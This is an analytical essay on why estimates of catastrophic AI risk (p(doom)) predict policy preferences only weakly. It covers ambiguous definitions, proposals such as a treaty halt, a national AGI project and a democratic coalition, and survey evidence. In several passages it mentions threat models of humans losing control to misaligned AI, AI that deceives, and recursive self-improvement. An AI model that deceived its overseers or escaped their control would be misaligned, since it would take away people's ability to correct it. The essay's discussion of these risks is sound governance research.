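# Why beliefs about catastrophic AI risk fail to predict preferences on international AI governance

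## What is the puzzle, and what do its terms mean?

International AI governance consists of the treaties, standards and informal understandings through which states try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. Much of it is still only proposed. A large part of the debate concerns catastrophic risk, which is the chance that AI causes mass death, a permanent loss of human control, or something worse. People in the field often summarize their view of the danger as p(doom), their probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster.

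That number is often a poor guide to the policy a person prefers. Some people who put the odds of disaster at one in ten or higher want a treaty that halts development. Others who give similar odds want their own government to build the most powerful systems first, or to race for a lead that no rival can contest. Some who think a catastrophe is unlikely still want binding international rules. How weakly risk estimates predict policy preferences is an empirical question, but part of the apparent mismatch comes from the number itself.

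### What p(doom) measures

The estimates span almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected several: 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun, another pioneer, lowest, at under 0.01%. These figures are not directly comparable because the people who gave them were not all answering the same question.

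People differ on what counts as doom. Some mean literal extinction, as Scribner noted, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. A reader of King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) invented two characters to show how this can cause misunderstanding. Alice gives a p(doom) of 90%, meaning that humans will probably lose power to AI but may survive. Bob takes "doom" to mean that everyone dies, so he gives 5% and says that building AI is worth the risk. He also thinks it 95% likely that humans lose power, but he accepts that outcome. Alice concludes that they disagree about the odds, though they expect nearly the same future and actually disagree about whether it is tolerable.

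People can also easily drop or change an estimate's time span. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend), wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) kept the time span. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quoted the post exactly but a few lines later restated it as a chance of destruction "by 2030", about four years away. If the yearly risk were constant, 10% over ten years would come to only about 4% over four, so the restatement more than doubles the estimate. King found people using the term for periods ranging from the next 5–10 years to the next 80–200. Some also use it for the chance of death given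 that someone builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work) or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field). A person who doubts that anyone will build either soon can therefore give a very low figure for the next decade and a very high one for what happens if someone builds superintelligence.

For questions of governance, the most important detail of an estimate is which policies it assumes. The risk on the current course is the probability of catastrophe if present competition and regulation continue. A conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe if governments adopt a specified policy. A p(doom) stated without its assumptions could be either of these, or an average over everything the person giving it thinks governments might do. Someone who expects the current course to end in disaster,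 but also expects governments to intervene, can honestly report a modest overall figure. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* complained that people treat the number like a constant of physics, although it might be far lower with effective global regulation than if nothing is done.

The wording of a survey question can easily introduce the assumption. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave their probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people attending a talk at Harvard nearly the same question, but told them to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The median answer was in the 40–60% band. Most of that gap probably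 reflects who chose to attend a talk about extinction, and AI had also advanced considerably between the surveys. But Kestin and Soares acknowledged that the added clause may also have raised estimates.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by having the same 272 experts rate 24 kinds of AI risk under two scenarios over the five years to 2030. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. When they assumed "pragmatic mitigations", which MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains as cost-effective efforts by organizations and governments, only five risks stayed above 10%. So the experts' estimates depended heavily on the policy they assumed. These estimates are not p(doom) figures, because an outcome counted as catastrophic if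 it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. Saeri and colleagues also caution that small changes in the severity scale could move individual risks across the 10% line.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic people in the debate, would rather people stopped quoting p(doom) numbers. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he argued that a useful estimate has to be conditional on what people do, and that two people with the same number may have "wildly different models" of how things work. He suggested asking instead which policy, at a minimum, would be enough to prevent extinction. One commenter asked whose policy he meant (a treaty's, an American regulator's or a company's), and another objected that policies change the odds of extinction but seldom determine whether it happens.

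Shendruk goes further and dismisses p(doom) as "a hunch with a percent sign", since nobody has data on AI-caused extinction. Hinton more or less agrees, and told CNN that anyone giving such numbers is making a wild guess. This is a good reason not to treat anyone's figure as a measurement of the risk, but a weaker reason to ignore the figures when studying what people want from governments, because people often act on hunches.

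### The policies on offer

Most proposals for the international governance of AI come down to one of these, or a mixture:

- A treaty to halt or cap development. Governments would agree to stop building more capable AI for a time or until some condition is met (a pause), or to keep it below a ceiling. A milder version, pacing, deliberately slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Either way the parties need verification, some means of checking that the others are doing what they promised.
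- Agreed limits on narrow dangers, often called red lines. Scientists meeting in Beijing in 2024 proposed, for instance, that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Other development would carry on.
- A coalition led by democracies, which would stay ahead of its rivals in AI and use that position to press them into accepting common rules.
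- A national AGI project: a state-led or state-directed effort to build AGI under one country's control.
- A race to a decisive lead, meaning an advantage in AI so large that rivals cannot contest the leader's terms.
- Binding international rules on harms that AI already causes, such as fraud and discrimination, or on sharing its benefits with countries that do not build it.
- No new rules, which leaves the matter to companies, markets and existing law.

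Several of these are compatible. A government could agree to red lines on biological weapons while funding a national AGI project, and a democratic coalition might well be racing for a decisive lead. But no government can keep racing while honouring a treaty that halts development.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lays out the case for a race, which is the least obvious of these to a newcomer. At some point AI systems do most of the work of developing better AI systems, a process known as recursive self-improvement. From then on, a small gap between the leader and everyone else widens by itself. The leader uses its advantage to develop new weapons and defences, until it could disarm its opponents with little loss to itself. This argument assumes that the builders can keep control of their AI systems. People who hold what the paper calls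 the "extinction doctrine" disagree with that assumption, but their views of how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become are broadly similar. A third group expects AI to take over much human work without killing everyone or giving one country control of the world.

### The expectation, and the statement that casts doubt on it

We would ordinarily expect people who think an AI catastrophe is more likely to be keener on international restraint. The likelier a disaster is, the more it is worth giving up to avoid it. An AI catastrophe would also cross borders, and one country's restraint achieves little if others continue developing AI. Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, made the same connection in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, saying that reducing the risk of extinction "will require global action" and as much effort as the world has given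 to the risk of nuclear war.

Very low and very high estimates of p(doom) do distinguish people with different views. *In partial defence of p(doom)* describes asking for the number in conversations with people who build AI at the leading companies. An answer below 1% shows that the two people disagree about the whole situation, while an answer of 80% means that they agree about the situation but still have to argue about what someone in that job should do. The number is a less reliable guide to governance preferences among people who already take the danger seriously.

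The press release accompanied the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. In the statement, released on 30 May 2023, researchers, executives and other public figures declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). Signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, as well as Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who headed three companies building the most advanced systems. Senior Chinese researchers also signed.

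The sentence left out every question that might have split the signatories, including who should reduce the risk, how, and how much progress in AI to give up for it. These omissions fit the organizers' aim, which was to open up discussion and make it common knowledge that many serious people were worried. They also made the sentence very easy to endorse. In a YouGov poll that July, which Kestin and Soares cite, 70% of American voters agreed with it.

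The split became visible later, and *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, by the physicist and campaigner Max Tegmark, describes it as a division into two camps. The first wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members typically argue that market pressure or China will lead someone to build superintelligence whatever happens, so it had better be their own company or country. The second says "don't race to superintelligence", because the result may be uncontrollable, tyrannical or fatal to everyone. According to Tegmark, members of both camps signed the 2023 sentence, but a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence divided them. Tegmark invited the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies to sign the 2025 statement, and none did. He adds that the first camp tends to favour voluntary commitments by companies, and the second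 binding safety standards like those for medicines.

This is one participant's account, and Tegmark was recruiting signatures in the same text. The camps are also defined by what people want to do about superintelligence, so they describe the disagreement without explaining it. Several people who replied did not fit the camps. One had signed the 2023 statement and would gladly have endorsed the 2025 demand for safety, but distrusted direct democracy and so refused to make the decision depend on public approval. A commenter from OpenAI objected that there is no agreed definition of superintelligence and that a prohibition would drive the work into secrecy. A third wanted ambitious global coordination, but also preparation in case it failed, and did not think a relatively responsible developer should stop alone. None of the three gave a low risk of catastrophe as their reason.

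The division between the camps has since shifted. Tegmark had placed Amodei in the first camp, but by September 2026 Amodei was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities. He still warned that not building the technology could leave it to authoritarian powers. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, treats Amodei's change of position as part of a wider shift among rival companies.

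### Three meanings of "fail to predict"

The claim that beliefs about risk fail to predict policy preferences may be logical, statistical or causal. One of these versions can be true while another is false, so evidence for one may not support another.

The logical claim is that an estimate does not imply a policy. Two people can share a p(doom), reason without error and still want opposite policies. A survey cannot establish or refute this claim. Establishing it takes an argument that shows which further beliefs are needed, besides the estimate, before any policy follows. The example of the 2023 signatories makes the claim plausible but does not prove it, because they could in principle have been confused or self-interested.

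The statistical claim is that, across many people, risk estimates are only weakly correlated with policy preferences. This could be false even if the logical claim is true. Dark clouds don't logically commit anyone to carrying an umbrella, but people are more likely to carry one when they see them. To test the statistical claim, researchers have to ask the same people about both the risk and specific policies, in a sample that includes people who aren't worried. The 2023 signatories are nearly useless for this test because they had all declared that the danger was serious. Their level of concern varies too little to explain much of the difference in their preferences, though it might explain more in the general public. The questions also need to be precise. If half the respondents take "doom" to mean extinction and half take it to mean loss of control, the measured link will probably be weaker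 than the real one.

The causal claim is that changing someone's estimate of catastrophic AI risk does not change the international governance they prefer. A correlation between the two would not refute this, because distrust of technology companies may lead people both to fear AI more and to favour regulation more. The claim could also be false even if the two were uncorrelated. A higher estimate might push people who trust foreign governments towards a treaty and people who distrust them towards a race, and the two effects could cancel out on average.

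Testing the causal claim requires changing people's estimates of the risk and measuring whether their policy preferences change too. Kestin and Soares did only the first part. Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk at Harvard on the case for expecting extinction, then took questions from Kestin and the audience. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Agreement with the 2023 sentence rose from 93% to 96%, though it had little room to rise. The survey didn't ask about a treaty, a national project or any other policy, so we don't know whether people whose estimates rose also changed what they wanted from their governments.

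## Which policies do people with high estimates of risk support?

Unlike that Harvard audience, most people who write about AI catastrophe have said what they want governments to do. Their proposals range from a worldwide halt to an American crash programme. Yet the proposals often share the premises that AI may soon far exceed human ability and that nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe.

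### Halting development by treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like today's techniques would kill everyone. On that view, nobody gains by building it first, and one careless developer anywhere is enough to cause the disaster, so a halt has to cover every country. In a note to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, they advise governments against starting with smaller steps, such as letting research continue while keeping the option to stop it later. They think the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand" and doubt that it will become much clearer in time to act.

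Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), a team at Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out a much longer proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their argument starts from a 10% chance of extinction rather than near certainty. They attribute this figure to many experts and argue that it is already far above the risk governments tolerate elsewhere. Nuclear regulators, for example, impose strict rules against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

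That is a reason for drastic action, but not yet for a halt in particular. Scher and colleagues favour a halt because they also judge that alignment research is immature, that the problem is probably hard, and that nobody knows how to solve it, including the regulators who would issue licences under a milder scheme. They also point out that a halt would help with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power, so it might appeal to people who don't fear losing control of AI.

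Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft describes this as a coordination problem, because nobody has an interest in building machines that go rogue but more capable AI has real benefits. The draft's fifteen articles would create a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its executive council. Since neither trusts the other, much of the text is about how each could check what the other is doing.

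The main limit is on the computing power that goes into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual sums that a chip performs):

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training would be illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need approval and the coalition would monitor their work.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train a model freely.

The upper limit is low enough that a developer could not legally repeat the training run for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models.

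Governments could enforce such a limit because training the most advanced models takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. Intelligence and police agencies would find existing chips, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a typical rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, they would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, which is slow by industry standards.

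But a cap on computing power weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling threefold each year. At that rate, after three years a training run just under the cap would produce a model that had previously needed 27 times as much computation. Eventually home computers would be enough. The draft would therefore also prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification, with exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think governments could enforce the ban because only thousands, or perhaps tens of thousands, of people have the skills to do this research. Inspectors would interview researchers, listen to whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used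 only approved methods.

Members would first use export controls, diplomatic pressure and sanctions against a country that openly defied the agreement. If those failed, they could take stronger measures to disrupt that country's AI work, which makes the draft similar to proposals for deterring AI projects by sabotage.

The halt has no fixed end. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift it once alignment researchers had spent years solving problems successfully and experts agreed that their methods worked. Lifting it would also require strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. All this might take decades. They concede that leaders may not wait that long, particularly if they suspect that someone is building superintelligence in secret. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a fixed initial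 period instead. A new organization, founded when the agreement began, would then specify the conditions under which development could safely continue, and a state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Setting the conditions later postpones the hardest question, but the people answering it should know more about the technology by then.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI, end America's technological lead, and create surveillance powers that a government could abuse. The draft has also quickly become dated. They meant it to stop AI before it could do much of the work of AI research. After that point, they warned, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which is far more intrusive. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors had been speeding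 up the whole field since about the summer.

Many people want a prohibition without having settled any of these details. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published the statement that divided his two camps, the Superintelligence Statement, in October 2025. It calls for a ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio signed, as did tens of thousands of others. The condition about public support does not depend on the odds of extinction, so even if every scientist agreed that a superintelligence would be safe, building it would remain illegal until the public strongly supported it.

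Refusing to sign is weak evidence that someone opposes a halt. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes trying to stop the race from trying to make it go well if nobody can stop it. A person can favour both, and some of those working on the second agree that a halt would be safer but think it unrealistic. The writer, a self-described pessimist about alignment, wants them to say publicly that a halt would still be good, and complains that far more money goes into coping with the race than into stopping it. If this is right, people's jobs and donations partly reflect what they think is achievable, so they are an unreliable guide to what people would prefer.

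### A national AGI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays, in June 2024. It is now a historical document but remains the best-known case for putting AGI development under one government. Aschenbrenner extrapolated growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms, and concluded that AGI by 2027 was plausible. He thought automated researchers might then make a decade of progress in a year or less and produce superintelligence. He considered controlling such systems an unsolved but solvable problem, and warned that failure during such a fast transition could easily be catastrophic.

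He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would be running some form of AGI project, which he called The Project. He did not think this required outright nationalization. The leading companies might agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their efforts, and might end up working with the government much as the big defence contractors do. Congress would spend enormous sums on chips and electricity. Allied democracies would join, and the core research team would move to a secure site.

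He thought this would be safer than private labs partly because no start-up could protect its models and research secrets from a determined Chinese intelligence effort, so a private American lead would not last. Only a government could provide that security. He also thought a public project would answer to a chain of command and be checked by courts and a legislature. If companies built superintelligence by themselves, a few chief executives might control something more powerful than a nuclear arsenal.

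He also regarded a secure lead as a safety measure. A leader two years ahead of its rival can use some of that time to work on alignment, whereas one only two months ahead can hardly stop when a test goes wrong without risking its lead.

That last argument depends on officials using the lead to slow down. Competition with China was a major reason for The Project, and it would also give them a motive to keep going. Scher and colleagues' objection to licensing applies here too, since a government does not know how to align a superintelligence any better than a company does.

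Aschenbrenner thought a treaty was fanciful, at least while the race was close. He argued that any government worried enough about AI to sign one would also understand that falling a few months behind might leave it behind permanently, so it would have a strong incentive to cheat. He wanted a deal later, once the United States was clearly ahead and could offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting rules on safety and on the spread of the technology.

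### Lead first, then negotiate

Dario Amodei also wanted democracies to be ahead in AI before they negotiated with anyone else, but he favored an alliance of states over a single national project. His company, Anthropic, had long held this position. In its statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, it listed keeping democracies in the lead as a central issue for the next summit, along with AI's risks and economic effects. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that he saw no way to persuade authoritarian countries to stop, given AI's economic and military value and the lack of any real means of enforcement.

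Amodei set out the alliance in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in which tens of millions of AI workers could be put to weapons research, military strategy and intelligence at once. He thought a nation even three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He also feared that AI would allow deeper and perhaps permanent forms of dictatorship, because it can be used to watch everyone and automated soldiers would not refuse an unlawful order. If these premises are right, it matters a great deal who is ahead, and a halt that let a dictatorship catch up could itself be a disaster.

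Members of Amodei's coalition would trade chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules, share AI's economic benefits and defend one another, and they would have to renounce AI-powered repression. Less democratic countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards, and they would have more reason to join as the benefits of membership grew. Ideally the whole world would eventually join. If it did not, the democracies would at least be in the strongest position to contain the governments that stayed out.

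Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind took a version of this to the G7 summit at Évian-les-Bains, France, that month. At a closed lunch on 17 June, they called for an American-led coalition to shape international rules on AI, according to anonymous sources in The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Amodei suggested that its members cooperate on access to the most advanced models, on the risks of cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and on a chip trade that excluded China. Sam Altman asked for an international forum to set globally accepted testing standards and give impartial advice on risks. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead a coalition, but the lunch produced no binding commitments. The timing was also awkward, because five days earlier the American government had imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's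 models, and the company had disabled both worldwide to comply.

The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* accepts Amodei's view of the danger but rejects his policy. "Amodei has the scale of the challenge right," it says, but it argues that rules confined to one coalition cannot contain risks that large. It proposes starting a United Nations process on verification before the next major leap in AI's abilities. A body whose legitimacy extends beyond any single bloc would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

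In September 2026, after a summer of faster progress and a serious incident involving OpenAI's agents, Amodei added restraint to his plan. Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. They check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for the others.
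2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need help from their governments, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

The steps need not come strictly in this order. Under Amodei's version of pacing, companies would take longer to align and safeguard each new model, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn what goes wrong by studying them. In his view, a pause in 2023 would have achieved very little, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the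 world.

For the third step, Amodei described several possible agreements, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists from easiest to hardest. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Getting America's adversaries to test models for dangerous abilities before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. Amodei argued that a country would lose little of its strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and that doing so might make everyone much safer. He compared it to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent.

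A complete pause would be the most demanding agreement. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that in December 2026 Amodei said he would support one only if it was verifiable and bound China too, and that he warned against the United States stopping alone. Scher and colleagues would accept both conditions, and their draft is largely an attempt to meet them. Amodei differs from them on how attainable and how desirable such an agreement is. A week earlier, in the follow-up to his September essay, he had called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", so he probably doesn't expect anyone to satisfy his conditions soon.

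### The estimates beside the policies

The table lists risk estimates that some of these people have given. Scher and colleagues quote the figures for Bengio and Amodei, and the figures for Hinton and Musk come from Scribner's collection.

| Person | Stated estimate of catastrophe | Date | Conditional on | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | None stated as a percentage; "everyone dies" | 2025 | Someone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques | A worldwide halt by treaty |
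| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | 2023 | None stated | A prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public approves |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Quoted in 2026 | None stated | The same prohibition as Bengio |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | None stated in *Situational Awareness* | 2024 | None stated | A national AGI project, then a deal with China |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Quoted in 2025 | None stated | A coalition of democracies, pacing, and limited agreements with rivals |
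| Elon Musk | Around 20% | Quoted in 2026 | None stated | Slower development across the industry |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | "Probably" a loss of control | November 2026 | Nobody substantially slows the AI companies | A pause, then an international slowdown |
| Ege Erdil | None stated | November 2026 | None stated | No pause yet; less hostility towards China |

Bengio's 20% lies inside Amodei's range, and Hinton's range overlaps with most of it. Yet Bengio and Hinton signed the call for a prohibition, and Amodei did not. This is only weak evidence that people with the same estimate can support different policies, because the estimates don't specify their conditions. Amodei may be assuming that democracies stay ahead and companies become more careful, while Hinton may be assuming that the race goes on as it is. If so, they disagree about the risk on the current course despite giving similar figures.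 In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) later came close to Yudkowsky's objection to such figures, calling it a mistake to imagine a fixed probability of disaster.

Another problem is that Bengio gave his figure two years before he signed the statement, and his estimate may have changed by then. Musk's row is the least informative. He has said he is building AI partly because others would build it without him, so we can infer little from his company's conduct about which policy he would choose for the world.

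### Different forecasts, similar advice

People who forecast different futures sometimes agree on much of what to do. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026) wrote in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that he had expected a debate, but that the two agreed on much more than he had thought they would.

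Kokotajlo thinks it more than 50% likely that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, and Erdil puts the chance at around 20%. The gap comes mostly from how far each thinks recursive self-improvement would go without more computing power. If it went far enough, AI systems might make ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect this soon, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and that progress will then accelerate a great deal.

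Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who believed that AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that people will probably lose control to misaligned AI systems in a couple of years "unless we substantially slow down the AI companies". Patel had left out this condition, which turned a risk on the current course into a prediction.

Kokotajlo and Erdil did not think the difference between 20% and 50% was very important. They agreed that either figure is high enough that civilization needs a plan that makes sense, and that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it is going to need a global treaty. This advice holds even if the forecast changes a lot, because better relations with China would do little harm if superintelligence is decades away and would take time to build if it is closer. However, the forecasts they compared were about the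 speed of progress, which is only one part of the risk. They also disagreed about how well vastly more powerful AI systems would treat people, and about how reassuring it is that current ones mostly seem nice.

They disagreed about a more demanding policy, pausing AI research and development. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Kokotajlo's group wants to pause as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, the group would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down as well.

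## How well does perceived risk predict policy preferences in surveys?

Public figures such as Amodei and Kokotajlo show that people who think the risk is high can favor different policies, but there are too few of them to show which beliefs and policies usually go together. Surveys can show this, but most pollsters publish answers about risk and policy separately, which reveals little about how they are related. A few academic studies analyze the two together, and they find a strong or weak link depending on which policy choice they measured.

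### An experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and picked one from each pair. The proposals could differ in their aim (people's safety or technological innovation), in who would write the rules (governments or technology firms), and in whether the rules were national or agreed by many countries.

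A conjoint experiment randomly varies the features of policy proposals, so any tendency to pick proposals with international rules must come from the rules themselves and not from something that happens to accompany them. Respondents also have to choose between proposals, which is harder than agreeing that safety and innovation are both good.

Across all seven countries, people were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed for safety. International rules and government authority each added only 2.9 points. The table gives the effects by country in percentage points, with brackets around those that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

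| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| China | (+1.3) | +10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| India | (+3.0) | (+1.6) | +5.4 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | (−3.0) | +7.0 |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | (+0.4) |

Respondents in China and the United States, the two countries that matter most to a treaty, did not share the public preference for international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference for national or international rules, even though they cared a great deal about safety. International rules added 5.0 points for AI in warfare but only 1.6 for policing, perhaps because weapons cross borders more obviously than police software does.

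Before showing respondents any proposals, Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI presents "an opportunity or a risk to human society", on a scale from 1 (always an opportunity) to 7 (always a risk). They compared people who answered 5 to 7 with those who answered 1 to 3. The more worried group preferred safety over innovation much more strongly. The two groups differed less on who should write the rules and on whether the rules should be national or international. Lundgren and Tallberg show this comparison in a graph and don't report a separate test for the national–international choice, so we can't conclude that perceived risk makes no difference to it.

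A different attitude did predict that choice. Respondents who agreed that their country should work with others on global problems, even at some cost to its sovereignty, clearly preferred international rules for AI. Those who disagreed showed essentially no such preference. This link is unsurprising because the two questions are nearly the same, except that only the second mentions AI. Still, it suggests that people apply their existing views on international cooperation to AI, rather than basing their preferences on how dangerous they think AI is.

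Seeing AI as a risk and favouring international cooperation were also almost unrelated. Their correlation was −0.09, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. If anything, people who worried more about AI were slightly less internationalist. This could weaken any overall link between worry about AI and demand for international rules, even if worry itself pushes people slightly towards such rules.

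Perceived risk was only weakly correlated (0.11) even with the general view that AI requires regulation, so differences in perceived risk account for about 1% of the differences in support. The correlation understates the connection because the relationship isn't linear. After adjusting for country, age, education, trust and other factors, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on the seven-point support scale than people who saw it as an opportunity, but people in the middle scored 0.21 points lower than the optimists. Many optimists evidently want AI regulated too. China had the most optimistic respondents of the seven countries and also the highest average support for regulation, at 5.6 out of 7, although Chinese respondents gave higher ratings to everything, which may just reflect how they use such scales.

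Lundgren and Tallberg randomized the proposals but not people's beliefs about AI, so the links with perceived risk may not be causal. For example, people who worried more also trusted technology companies less (a correlation of −0.37).

### Perceived risk and support for bans

Perceived risk is a much better predictor of whether people want to slow or ban AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers that 1,099 American adults gave to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey in mid-2023. It measured perceived risk by averaging agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States, and future generations.

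They built two policy scales in the same way. One covered public campaigns and government regulation to slow AI down. The other covered bans on developing AGI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train such systems, and on developing sentient AI. The last two bans were explicitly global.

The correlation between perceived risk and support for slowing AI was 0.60, and for the bans it was 0.64. Bullock and colleagues then adjusted for demographics, how often people encountered AI, and their trust in governments, AI companies and AI systems. Each extra point on the seven-point risk scale was still associated with roughly 0.6 more points of support for the bans and 0.5 more for slowing down. Adding perceived risk to their statistical model increased the share of variation in support for the bans that it explained from 20% to 46%.

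This is the best evidence that beliefs about risk do predict policy preferences, including preferences about global policy. It probably overstates the link, though, because some people tend to agree with any survey statement, and agreeing with any item on the risk scale or the ban scale meant more worry or more support. Bullock and colleagues ran a standard check for this distortion and found no sign of a serious problem, but they acknowledge that the check isn't conclusive. I would expect a smaller correlation if half the statements were reversed.

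Respondents to the ban questions also didn't have to weigh a global ban on huge data centres against a national ban, a licensing scheme or an American lead over China. High agreement with the ban therefore shows that worried people want restraint, but not that they want it to be international.

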